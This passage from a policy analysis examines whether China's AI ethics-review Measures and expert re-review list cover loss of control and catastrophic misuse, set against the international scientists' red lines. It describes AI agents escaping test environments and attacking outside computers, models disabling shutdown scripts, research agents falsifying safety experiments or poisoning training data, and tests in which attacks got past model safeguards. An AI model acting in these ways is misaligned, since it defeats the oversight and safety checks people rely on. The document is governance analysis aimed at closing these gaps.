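| With what consequence? | Delayed release or restricted access above a cyber threshold; no further training or deployment without an approved safety case; termination of all copies if the model crosses a red line |

Suppose a company in Hangzhou plans a training run above the compute threshold and registers it before starting. Halfway through, a test shows that the model finds software vulnerabilities almost as well as a professional attacker, which puts it above the early-warning level. The company writes a safety case and pauses the run until independent experts have approved it. If a later test shows that the model can carry out a seriously damaging attack on its own, it has crossed a red line and the company must shut down every copy.

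The Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London texts give no figure for any threshold and do not name the Chinese authority that would receive the registrations. They say little about what should happen to developers that fail to register, beyond suggesting that countries make market access conditional on common safety standards.

### Signatories with a role in Chinese governance

Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi sat on the Ministry of Science and Technology's National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee in 2023, according to Concordia AI. The committee issued the 2021 ethical norms and advises on policy, but unlike a company's ethics committee, it does not review individual projects. Zeng Yi's role directing a research centre on AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences is also different from reviewing projects.

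Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, both work at CAICT, where Wei directs the AI institute. They could in principle carry ideas from the dialogues into the ethics-review standards that CAICT has been planning. But their signatures did not commit CAICT, which gave loss of control "medium-low priority" four months after they signed a statement about early signs of it.

None of the signatories appears to have proposed ethics review as the means of oversight. The Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not mention it, and neither does IDAIS in its summary of the Shanghai statement. The closest passage is in the Venice statement, which suggests that states help establish ethical norms for AI engineering. Engineers would have a personal duty to protect the public interest, as doctors and lawyers do. Such a duty might encourage an engineer to report a dangerous model, but it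 would not create a committee to examine it.

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao also co-wrote a 2023 article, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, with 20 other experts. Concordia AI reports that they asked governments to register frontier systems and evaluate them for dangerous capabilities, and asked major companies and public funders to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Their request on ethics was therefore for funding. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, signed the Shanghai statement, but no dialogue adopted his organisation's 2023 suggestion about ethics review.

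The statements do not mention ethics review, but this is only weak evidence that the scientists think it unsuitable. They were writing for many governments and would naturally have avoided a procedure specific to China. Still, an official who wanted to use ethics review for frontier risks could not cite these statements as support.

### Self-improving AI at the World AI Conference

Self-improvement has since become a subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI gathering. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote address in July 2026, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Xue Lan and Shanghai AI Lab's Zhou Bowen were among the speakers at a safety forum that Concordia AI held during the conference. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists recursive self-improvement among the forum's topics, alongside open weights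 and global governance, but this does not show that either man took a particular position on self-improvement.

Concordia AI reports that Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, said at the 2025 conference that AI was already showing a capacity for self-improvement. He argued that once AI controlled its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". TC260 later raised a very similar concern in its preface to version 3.0 of the Framework. Zheng is not among the listed IDAIS signatories, but he had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, on AI three months before the conference.

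The Beijing red line is stricter than a call for vigilance because, read literally, it requires human assistance as well as approval. A company would cross it if its managers authorised an AI system to train its own successor and then left the system to work alone.

### How close the statements are to government policy

IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* likens such dialogues to "track II" diplomacy, in which participants do not officially represent their governments, so the statements do not commit the Chinese state to anything. But on the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. A press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* interpreted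 the officials' presence as "tacit official endorsement". That probably claims too much, since officials can welcome a proposal without intending to adopt it.

The signatories' positions are better evidence of influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council. It also lists Xue, Yao and Fu among the leading figures of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of institutions that represents China abroad on AI safety and advises the government. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also lists Zeng as part of CnAISDA's leadership. According to Concordia AI, an official from China's economic planning agency said in 2025 that institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", but the Carnegie Endowment considers CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government unclear.

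The government's positions are closest to the scientists' on general aims. In 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and its Global AI Governance Initiative supported testing and assessment based on risk levels. Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 conference that humanity should always control AI. Concordia AI's summaries of the Initiative (2023) and of Li's remarks (2025) include no duty to stop training at a red line.

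Chinese companies have voluntarily committed to only part of what the scientists have asked for. At CnAISDA's 2025 conference session, CAICT and an industry alliance released updated safety commitments, which 22 companies had signed. The companies promised to test their models and prevent risks in "frontier fields", but Concordia AI found that the text did not define those risks and that the companies had disclosed little about their individual safety practices.

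## Whether the rules reach loss of control and dangerous autonomy

The scientists in the international dialogues wanted independent experts to examine dangerous models. Chinese ethics review can also bring in outside experts, but only for projects that fall under Article 2 of the 2026 Measures and are on the re-review list. Article 2 determines which projects need ethics review, and the list identifies those that also need expert re-review. If a project falls under Article 2 but is not on the list, only the developer's own committee or a service centre the developer hires reviews it.

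Neither Article 2 nor the list mentions loss of control, so the answer depends on how far their general terms stretch.

### Which projects fall under Article 2

In Geopolitechs' translation, Article 2 covers AI research, technological development and other scientific activities in China that "may pose ethical risks or challenges" in five areas: human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment, and sustainable development. It also covers any activity for which another law or regulation requires ethics review. Zhong Lun's *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, a law-firm guide to the 2023 Measures, gives examples of such rules, including those on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media).

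The five areas are broad, and the word "may" sets a low bar. An agent that nobody could shut down would plausibly threaten life or public order, and a project can qualify even if its developer does not expect this outcome. The areas are probably only examples, since the matching list in the 2023 Measures ends with "等" ("and the like") and the English version of MIIT's 2025 draft introduces the areas with "such as".

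The 2023 Measures give little support to a developer who objects that an escaping agent is a technical danger unrelated to ethics. Article 52 defines ethical risk as a risk in research or development identified "从伦理视角" (from an ethical perspective), a circular definition that excludes almost nothing. The 2021 ethical norms also made human control a basic requirement, and the research institute under MIIT counted loss of control among its five ethical risks. China Daily's *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026), a commentary on the new Measures, lists autonomous decision-making as an ethical risk alongside algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a July 2026 Fudan University report by 杨 and colleagues, treats even superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a subject for ethics.

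The weaker point is who applies Article 2. Under Article 9 of the 2023 Measures, an organisation assesses the ethical risk of each project using a method its own committee wrote. The project leader applies for review only if the assessment finds that the project falls within the rules. A leader who associates ethical risk with discrimination and deepfakes, the two examples in the explanation by MIIT's science and technology department, could honestly conclude that a coding agent raises no ethical issue, and the committee might then never receive an application.

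Article 2 is also clearer about building AI than about using it. A company that uses an existing agent is not obviously doing research or development. In December 2024, Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued a broader guideline, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), which repeated categories from the 2023 Measures and added activities involving the management, development, supply and use of AI. Using an agent could therefore require a review there. The 2026 Measures allow provinces to write their own detailed rules, and gov.cn lists refining such rules among the tasks of the pilot programme that began in May 2026, so whether using an agent requires a review may differ between provinces.

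The Measures also apply only to activities within China. If engineers in Beijing trained a model on rented computers abroad, their company could argue that part of the work fell outside the Measures.

Despite these gaps, Article 2 very probably covers the development of frontier models and agents in China. TC260 has described models that disable shutdown scripts and break into outside systems, so a developer could hardly claim that frontier development poses no possible risk to public order or life.

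### The three items on the re-review list

The re-review list is much narrower. It names the development of:

1. human–machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health;
2. algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
3. highly autonomous automated decision-making systems for scenarios with safety or personal health risks.

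Only the third item is about autonomy. The first would cover, for example, a brain implant that adjusts a patient's mood. The second could cover many chatbots, although the exemption for registered services limits its practical effect.

The autonomy item's wording already appeared in the 2023 Measures, as the last of seven items on a list that also covered embryo research and the synthesis of new species. MIIT's 2025 draft kept the wording, and the final 2026 Measures left it unchanged after public consultation. The table below goes through the Chinese wording phrase by phrase.

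| Wording | Meaning | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 面向……场景 | for, or aimed at, scenarios | Do tests and internal use count as scenarios? |
| 存在安全、人身健康风险 | in which there are risks to safety or personal health | Does 安全, which can also mean "security", include computer security? |
| 等 | and the like | Which other risks or scenarios count? |
| 具有高度自主能力 | with a high degree of autonomous ability | How much autonomy is "high"? |
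| 自动化决策系统 | automated decision-making system | Is a model a "system" before anyone connects it to tools? |
| 研发 | research and development | Does running an existing system count? |

The Chinese sentence attaches the risks to the scenario the system is intended for. Ability matters in that the system must be highly autonomous, but skill at hacking or deception would not put a system on the list if its developer intended it for a harmless setting.

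Some English versions lose the link between the risk and the scenario in which a system is used. Geopolitechs keeps it, as does *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026), which describes systems "deployed in safety-critical or health-risk scenarios". But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that published a translation of the 2023 Measures, summarised the item as systems "that could endanger human life", and Concordia AI described systems that "pose risks to safety or personal health". In these two versions, the danger comes from the system itself, wherever people use it. A reader who relied on them would think the list covered far more AI development than the Chinese wording suggests.

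All four versions leave out "等". In the Chinese, it comes after the two risks and directly before "scenarios", so it could refer to other kinds of risk or scenario. But Chinese writers sometimes use "等" to end a complete list, in which case it would add nothing here.

The list does not define high autonomy either. One possible yardstick is the ethical guideline on driving automation that MOST released in July 2025. According to *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025), the guideline proposes different norms for different types of system. Its scale runs from Level 0 (emergency assistance) to Level 5 (full automation), and it distinguishes assisting a driver from driving, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*.

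A committee could apply that distinction to other machines. For example, an AI system would be assisting if it suggested a valve setting to an engineer, and acting autonomously if it turned the valve itself. The distinction is less helpful for a general agent, which may choose its own intermediate steps and move between tasks that nobody listed in advance. Zhu reports that Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics in the industrial and information technology sector, has called for measurable technical indicators to replace abstract ethical principles. A measure of autonomy would be a useful first indicator.

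### The case for a narrow reading

On a narrow reading, a system is on the list only if its developer intends it for a setting where a wrong decision could hurt people, such as a road, hospital or chemical plant. Zhong Lun comes closest to this view. Its English version requires scenarios that present "clear safety or health concerns", although the Chinese has no word for "clear".

The best argument for this reading is a comparison with the item on public opinion, one line earlier. That item covers models, applications and systems based on what they can do, whatever their setting. The autonomy item covers only systems and adds a condition about the scenario. Since the drafters had just written a test based on ability, they presumably meant something different when they wrote about scenarios.

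Other parts of the ethics rules focus on intended use. Applicants must state the expected fields of application and user groups, and Article 6 encourages work on assessing ethical risk by application scenario. MOST has issued guidance for particular fields, first for driving and then, in August 2026, for AI in medical imaging (*人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*).

Requiring expert re-review for every agent that might do harm somewhere would also force provincial authorities to convene panels for a large part of the industry. MIIT's science and technology department presents the exemption for registered services as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Liang Zheng, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua, told Yicai that regulation should leave room for prudent innovation and accept failure. Officials who share these aims would hesitate to extend the list by interpretation.

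On this reading, "等" could still add risks similar to the ones named, such as serious damage to property or the environment, without bringing in systems that are not tied to a dangerous setting.

### The case for a broad reading

On a broad reading, the item covers any highly autonomous system whose development or use creates a serious danger, including danger inside the developer's own computer systems. The clearest published support for this reading is Concordia AI's 2023 comment that the item might cover a broad category of AI, though Concordia AI also considered the exact meaning of some items on the list unclear.

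The list's purpose is a stronger argument than the comment. Article 25 of the 2023 Measures, in CSET's translation, creates the list for "emerging" activities that "may generate significant ethical risks and challenges". A frontier agent that resists shutdown fits that description at least as well as a hospital robot does. Yet on the narrow reading, experts would check the ethics review of the robot and might never hear of the agent.

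The wording can also be read broadly. If "安全" includes security, a setting with a risk of computer intrusion can qualify even if nobody is likely to be physically injured. A scenario need not be a customer's premises, since agents also act in test environments and on laboratories' research computers. "等", in its usual open-ended sense, suggests that the drafters did not want to limit the item to the two risks they named.

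Zhong Lun offers three criteria for deciding whether an activity belongs on the list: the inherent risks of the technology, including whether people can control it; the likelihood and severity of ethical harm; and the justification for the activity, including its target users or scenarios. The first two would favour listing a frontier agent regardless of its intended use. But the criteria do not appear in the 2023 Measures, and they are more useful to officials drawing up a list than to a committee applying one.

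The narrow reading fits the wording better. The broad reading covers most frontier projects only by stretching "面向" ("aimed at") to include settings where the developer never meant the system to act. It is most convincing when the intended setting itself carries a security risk, as when a company builds an agent to run its own research computers, and least convincing for a model with no intended setting.

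In practice, the item's reach depends largely on who interprets it. Article 5 of the 2023 Measures requires the ethics committee to decide whether a proposed project is on the list, and the 2026 Measures apply this article to AI committees. A company's own committee therefore decides whether outsiders will check its opinion. Expert re-review can add 30 days and leads to more frequent follow-up, so the company has a reason to prefer the narrow reading, and its committee could adopt that reading in good faith. MIIT has the authority to interpret the 2026 Measures together with other departments, but its science and technology department's explanation repeats the autonomy item without defining any of its terms.

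### Four cases

The four projects below show how the readings differ. Neither the Measures nor MIIT's explanation discusses these cases, so the results are inferences from the wording.

Suppose a Chinese grid company develops an agent that balances supply and demand in one city by opening and closing switches itself. A mistake could cut off power to a hospital. The project falls under Article 2, and it is on the re-review list on either reading. If the agent only advised a human dispatcher, the company could argue that it was not highly autonomous.

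Even in the clear case, the list covers the grid project, not the general model inside it. If the grid company built its agent on another developer's model, the experts could ask about that model, but one customer connecting it to a power grid would not make the developer's work on it a listed activity.

If a laboratory trains a large general model and describes its expected use as "general assistance", Article 2 probably applies, because the model may pose risks in several of the named areas. On the narrow reading, the autonomy item does not cover the model, because it is not intended for any dangerous setting. The model also may not be a decision-making system until someone gives it tools and a goal.

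A supporter of the broad reading could reply that a general-purpose model is also a model for hospitals and power stations. That argument is more plausible if the laboratory trains the model to act as an agent. But this reading would put nearly every general-purpose agent on the list, including fairly weak ones, and the reference to scenarios would lose most of its meaning. The laboratory could also influence the result through its application. If it named industrial control as an expected use, the case for listing the same model would be much stronger, so the laboratory has an incentive to say little about possible uses.

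The third project is an agent that writes code, runs experiments and helps train the laboratory's next model, with no plan for public release. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) explains how such an agent could cause harm without ever reaching a customer. The agent might falsify safety experiments, put dangerous goals into other models' training data, or use the laboratory's computers for unauthorised research. Researchers from Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan and Tsinghua helped write the paper.

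Building the research agent is AI development, so Article 2 should apply. If the laboratory only used an existing agent, Article 2 could still cover the research project, though the project leader might regard the agent as an ordinary programming tool. On the narrow reading, neither case would be on the list, because a wrong decision in an AI laboratory does not ordinarily injure people. On the broad reading, a new research agent probably would be, because its intended setting includes the laboratory's code and computers, and the security risks there are close enough in kind to the named safety risks for "等" to cover them.

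Listing would also give the government more information. A Chinese developer has to register a listed project on the national ethics platform within 30 days of approval, with its plan and the results of both reviews. The rules do not require this for an unlisted project. Clymer and colleagues observed in 2025 that the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release and had no mechanism for tracking models used internally. They recommended that developers quickly tell their governments about catastrophic risks arising from AI-accelerated research.

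A committee's approval may not satisfy the Beijing red line against AI improving itself without human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. They want developers to understand the safety-critical details of training and testing even when agents do most of the work. A single vote before the project began would not provide that understanding, because the agent could change its methods many times before the next review.

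In the fourth case, a developer tests an agent in an isolated environment, and the agent breaks out and attacks outside computers, broadly as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Article 2 covers the test if it covers the project, because testing is part of development and the application has to describe the testing methods. The list is harder to apply. On the narrow reading, a coding assistant would not be on it even if the developer was testing its ability to hack, because the intended users are ordinary programmers.

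On the broad reading, the hacking test itself could count as a risky scenario. The developer would probably answer that it had built the isolated environment to remove the risk. Before the escape, a committee could reasonably accept this answer, especially if it had no evidence that the agent could break out.

| Case | Article 2 | Re-review list, narrow reading | Re-review list, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
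| Agent controlling part of a power grid | Yes | Yes, if it acts without a person approving each step | Yes |
| General model with no stated use | Probably | Not under the autonomy item | Doubtful, but more likely if the developer trains it as an agent |
| Internal agent that automates AI research | Yes, if the company develops it; less clear if it uses an existing agent | No | Probably, if the company develops it |
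| Agent that escapes during a test | Yes, as part of the development project | Only if the finished product is for a risky setting | Possibly, if the test counts as a scenario |

On the narrow reading, only the grid agent is certain to reach outside experts, and engineers already know its dangers from other automated equipment. The experts would probably not see the internal research agent, although it is much closer to the loss of control that the scientists described.

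### When a dangerous ability appears after approval

A developer may not discover what a model can do until the project is well under way. Under Article 17 of the 2026 Measures, the project leader must look for and report changes in risk. Article 20 of the 2023 Measures lists two causes of such changes, changes to the project plan and changes in the external environment, and again adds "等". The committee weighs the risks against the benefits and recommends continuing or suspending the work. It carries out a new review if necessary.

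Suppose a committee approves a coding agent in January, before training starts. In April, the company's testers find that the agent can get around the limits of its test environment. The plan and the outside world are the same as in January. The company might say the risk was there all along and only its knowledge has changed.

This would be a weak excuse, because models acquire abilities during training, and the agent that exists in April has abilities that no system in the project had in January. Article 17 also refers to changes in ethical risk without limiting their causes. The leader should report the discovery, and the committee could suspend the project.

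It is less certain that outside experts would become involved. Article 25 of the 2026 Measures provides for a new ethics review and an application for expert re-review when ethical risks change significantly. The more natural reading is that a project returns to the experts only if it was already on the list, because the provision follows a sentence about listed projects, in the part of the Measures on expert re-review, and MIIT's science and technology department presents it in the same context. Read alone, though, the provision could apply to any project.

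The coding agent might still reach them if the committee held a new review and decided the project now belonged on the list. On the narrow reading, the April discovery would not affect that decision, because the agent's intended setting has not changed. On the broad reading, the agent's proven ability to escape would be a good reason to list the project.

The Measures do not define a "significant" change and contain nothing like the early-warning threshold in the Venice statement, where a particular level of ability would lead to stricter checks. A careful committee could partly fill this gap by naming test results that the leader must report and approving the agent only while it stays below them. Such a limit could have legal force, since Article 47 of the 2023 Measures makes it a violation to exceed a project's approved scope, but no rule requires a committee to set one.

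Gradual change could attract even less attention. Two committee members can use the simplified procedure for minor modifications that do not worsen the balance of risk and benefit, and for follow-up reviews when the project has had no major adjustments. A company that trained the same agent for another three months under the original plan could argue that it had made no adjustment. The Measures do not specify when a new version of a model becomes a new project.

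The duty to report also depends on someone finding the dangerous capability. Applicants describe their own testing methods, and the Measures do not require a dangerous-capability evaluation. If the testers in April had not checked whether the coding agent could break out, the project leader would have had nothing to report.

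## Whether the rules reach catastrophic misuse

An agent that breaks out of its test environment does harm while its developer is still working on it. Catastrophic misuse usually comes later, when someone outside the company uses a finished system for a purpose its developer never intended. The developer, not that user, will apply to an ethics committee, and may truthfully describe the model as a tool for students, chemists or programmers.

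Some of the review criteria are poorly suited to catastrophic misuse. Under controllability in Article 15, the committee checks whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" the system's basic operation, in Geopolitechs' translation. A model that faithfully carried out a terrorist's instructions would pass that part of the review.

### Foreseeable misuse and the "expected application"

Article 12 of the 2026 Measures requires the applicant to assess the potential ethical risks "arising from the expected application" of the technology. On a narrow reading, this covers only the risks of using the system as the developer intends. The developer of a chemistry assistant would then discuss wrong answers and leaked data, but could leave out the risk that someone uses the assistant to make poison gas.

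On a broader reading, misuse is a risk of the expected application. The developer of a public chatbot expects it to answer users' questions and can foresee that a few users will ask for help with a crime. The general wording of the rules supports this reading. Article 2 covers work that may endanger life and health or public order, without specifying who would do the harm. Under AGORA's text of the 2023 Measures, researchers are to "objectively assess and treat with caution" the risks of applying their work, and the text does not limit this to intended applications. Committees must also weigh a project's risks against its benefits.

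The broader reading is better, but neither set of Measures mentions misuse by outsiders. A committee is entitled to ask about such misuse, but if it does not, an applicant who leaves it out has not clearly broken a rule.

Official warnings make it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen the misuse. On 27 November 2025, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". Dual-use chemicals have ordinary industrial uses but can also go into weapons. The newsletter AI Safety in China considers this the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight the problem. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI. The newsletter suggests that the focus on chemicals may be due to a workshop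 on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

The closest official statement on biology came from Wang Lihong of the CAC on 1 September 2026. According to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, Wang said that AI had made it easier to start work in ethically sensitive areas of research, including biology and genetics, and could lead to more violations of research ethics. Wang's remarks make AI's use in biology a subject for ethics review, but they do not clearly refer to weapons, since an amateur who edited human embryos would also violate research ethics.

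Officials have spoken more directly about cyberattacks, though partly about attacks from abroad. In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. Ethics review could not cover those models, because it applies only to work done in China.

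None of these statements instructs a committee to examine misuse. Their effect on a review depends on the kind of model, as three hypothetical projects show.

### A biological design model from a life-science laboratory

A life-science institute in Guangzhou trains a model on protein sequences to propose new enzymes for making medicines. Someone else might use the same model to design a toxin. Such tools are becoming part of ordinary laboratory work. *AI × Bio* (2026), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua, describes AI as a new kind of research infrastructure connecting the whole cycle from hypothesis through design to experiment.

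Researchers from Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions have tested the safeguards of existing protein models using SafeProtein, a framework that includes a benchmark of 429 known toxin and virus proteins. AI Safety in China reported that up to 70% of their attacks on widely used models such as ESM3 and DPLM2 succeeded, meaning that the models reproduced harmful sequences or structures despite their filters. This is good evidence that the filters are weak, but poor evidence of how much the models would help an attacker, because the proteins were already known and a sequence is far from a usable weapon.

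Article 2 of the 2026 Measures applies to the Guangzhou project because the model may pose a risk to life and health, but the project leader could overlook this. Under the 2023 Measures, life scientists must seek review whenever they work with human participants, human samples or laboratory animals, which are easy to recognise. A model trained on public protein data involves none of these, so someone has to judge its risks before the project reaches a committee.

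The institute's own ethics committee would do the review, or a service centre would if the committee lacked the required members. The institute's committee would be better placed than most, since some of its members are probably biologists. But the rules do not require expertise in biosecurity, and a specialist the committee invites can advise but not vote.

No outside panel would normally check the committee's opinion. The model is not highly autonomous, does not influence public opinion and does not merge with a human body, so it matches none of the three items on the re-review list for AI. The wider list annexed to the 2023 Measures has four items on the life sciences, but three of them, which cover human stem cells in animal embryos, genetic changes to human reproductive cells and embryos, and brain implants, have little to do with weapons.

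The remaining item covers research on synthesising new species that would strongly affect human health, values or the environment. It would probably apply if the institute used its model to design a new microbe and then made it, but it would not normally apply to the model alone. A toxin is not a species, and a more dangerous strain of a known virus usually belongs to the same species. A broad reading might treat design as the first step of synthesis, but the institute could finish its project without making any organism.

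Chinese officials have drafted a more precise item for export controls. In October 2026, MOST and the Ministry of Commerce proposed additions to China's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export. According to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exporting specified technology for genetically modifying pathogens and for directed gain-of-function work, which gives a pathogen new abilities. Neither ethics list has an equivalent item for laboratory experiments or for models that could help design them.

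### A general model that helps a novice

In the second case, a Beijing company trains a general model, and a person without scientific training later uses it to overcome an obstacle in making a weapon. The application described the expected users as the general public, which includes this person. A committee could therefore consider this misuse without reading "expected application" very broadly.

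Article 2 applies here too, and the company's committee or a service centre would do the first review. The autonomy item on the re-review list probably would not cover the model. The public opinion item might cover it, unless the exemption for registered services applies.

The experts would then be examining the model because of its influence on opinion, though they would be free to ask about weapons too. But the authority must choose experts in fields related to the project, and for a chatbot it might well choose specialists in language models and online content. Someone would have to recognise the weapons risk beforehand to appoint an expert who could judge it.

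Evidence of misuse risk is also harder to obtain for a general model than for a protein model. Much of the chemistry a general model can explain is in textbooks, so a reviewer needs to find out how much better a novice would do with the model than with a library and a search engine. The company cannot test this when it first applies for review, because the model has not been trained yet. After training, it would need a controlled comparison or a set of expert-written questions, and the Measures require neither.

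Chinese specialists largely agree that AI increases biological risk. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has argued that AI can make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials, especially when someone has fine-tuned a model to remove its safety training. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference in Hong Kong that models would soon be capable enough in biology that harm was entirely possible. He thought biological risks might be harder to control than cyber risks because legitimate and harmful uses are harder to tell apart, according to *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

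Tencent said that the biological capability of its newly released model, Hy4, was well below a high-risk threshold the company had set for itself. An ethics committee could build on this practice by asking where the threshold lies, who measured the model, and what Tencent would do if its next model exceeded the threshold. Without such questions, the company both sets the threshold and decides whether a model exceeds it.

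### A coding model that can attack computers

The third project is a coding model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Its developer describes it as a tool for defenders, who need to find weaknesses before they can repair them. Attackers need the same ability, so the application could be honest and still describe a model that criminals would want.

In November 2025, CAICT tested how well coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai refuse to help attackers. Non-experts often obtained working attack code, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without modification. The models refused fewer than 40% of advanced attacks on their safeguards. When testers gave them existing code to rewrite for malicious purposes, the models resisted 53.7% of the time.

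These figures measure safeguards more than skill. Code that works in a test may still fail against a well-defended network. Researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and other institutions ran seven leading models through PACEbench, a more realistic test of cyberattack ability. The models managed some simple attacks but did much worse in networks of several machines, and none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded in 2025 that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks.

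That conclusion may already be out of date. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the UK AI Security Institute had estimated in July that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability.

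A coding model of this kind falls under Article 2 because a large cyberattack could disrupt public order, and an attack on hospitals could kill people. The company's committee would review the model and should find this easier than the biological cases, since a software company has engineers who understand computer security. But many of them may be working on the product, so the committee may need outside security specialists.

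The gap is in expert re-review, because on the narrower reading of the autonomy item, hacking ability alone does not put a system on the list for it. An agent built to test power station control systems would probably qualify, but a general coding assistant that was equally good at hacking probably would not.

### Open-weight release

In all three cases, a company that runs the model on its own servers can still block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model after release. It can also use the logs that committees check for under the 2026 Measures. Once the company has published the weights, it can do none of this to other people's copies, and a committee's power to suspend or end a project applies only to the company's own work. How much misuse a review can prevent therefore depends on whether it takes place before the weights are published.

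| When reviewers see the model | What they can know | What they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The plan, the data sources and the intended uses | Training, and everything after it |
| After training, before release | Test results, including how easily someone could remove the safeguards | Publication of the weights |
| After release | Reports of actual misuse | Further training and later versions, but not the use of existing copies |

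A review at the middle stage would be the most useful for deciding whether to release open weights, but the Measures do not require one. The committee reviews a project before it starts and then at least every 12 months, or every six months if the project is on the re-review list. A company could get approval in January, finish training in May and publish the weights in June without returning to the committee, provided it had followed its plan and noticed no change in risk.

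The company might not have told the committee that it planned to publish the model's weights. The application papers listed in the 2026 Measures include the products a project will create, but not specifically how they will be released. The papers listed in the 2023 Measures do include how the applicant will announce the results, and a project that goes to expert re-review must supply those papers as well. The experts would therefore be more likely than the first committee to learn about a planned open-weight release, although they see far fewer projects.

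A committee could close much of this gap by approving the training but requiring the company to submit test results before publishing the weights. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 illustrates what the company could do in between. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the two weeks to evaluate safety with vetted security partners. It contrasts this temporary measure with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai's delay was shorter than the 30 days a committee normally has for a decision. A longer review would be a real burden for laboratories that publish new models every few months.

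The committee could also ask for safeguards that are harder to remove. A team at South China University of Technology trained models to answer harmful requests with harmless, irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee in reply to a question about bombs. If an attacker later fine-tunes such a model to be harmful, it loses much of its ability to follow any instructions. Researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua tried to erase dangerous knowledge from a model's internal calculations so that retraining could not restore it. Both teams reported better benchmark results than earlier methods. Those results don't prove that every attack would fail, and a developer cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

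Ethics review has an advantage over other Chinese AI rules in addressing catastrophic misuse because it can cover open-source models. A group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* in 2025 that China's AI regulation focuses on service providers and exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. They warned of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and suggested more caution with frontier ones. Neither set of ethics Measures exempts open-source work, so an ethics committee can examine a model that its developer intends to publish but never to offer as a service.

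Committees would still be reluctant to block such releases, because open models are a large part of China's AI strategy. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider it an unacceptable risk to distribute them openly. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, after more restricted American models proved less useful.

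The government has since proposed its own check. The October 2026 draft export rules would ban the export of AI with strong offensive abilities, such as a high success rate in creating and running malicious code. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that exporting a frontier model's weights would require a licence if the model had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10^26 calculations in training, or ranked in the top ten of a leaderboard. The Commerce Ministry cited the danger that non-state actors would use AI to attack critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

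Unlike the ethics rules, the draft links a government decision to measured abilities and to the moment of transfer. But it concerns exports, so it would not stop someone in China from misusing a Chinese model. The ministries also plan automatic licensing for open-source AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that what counts as an export is less clear for a model than for a physical product. The draft excludes technology already in the public domain, so it would not cover weights that a company had published before the rules took effect.

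## General-purpose models and the exemption for registered services

A Chinese company that trains a large chatbot is more likely to need expert re-review for the chatbot's ability to influence opinion than for any dangerous capability. The second item on the re-review list covers models, applications and systems that can influence opinion, whether or not they could help someone make a weapon. But companies have to register most public chatbots with the CAC, and Article 26 of the 2026 Measures may exempt registered chatbots from expert re-review.

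### The public-opinion item

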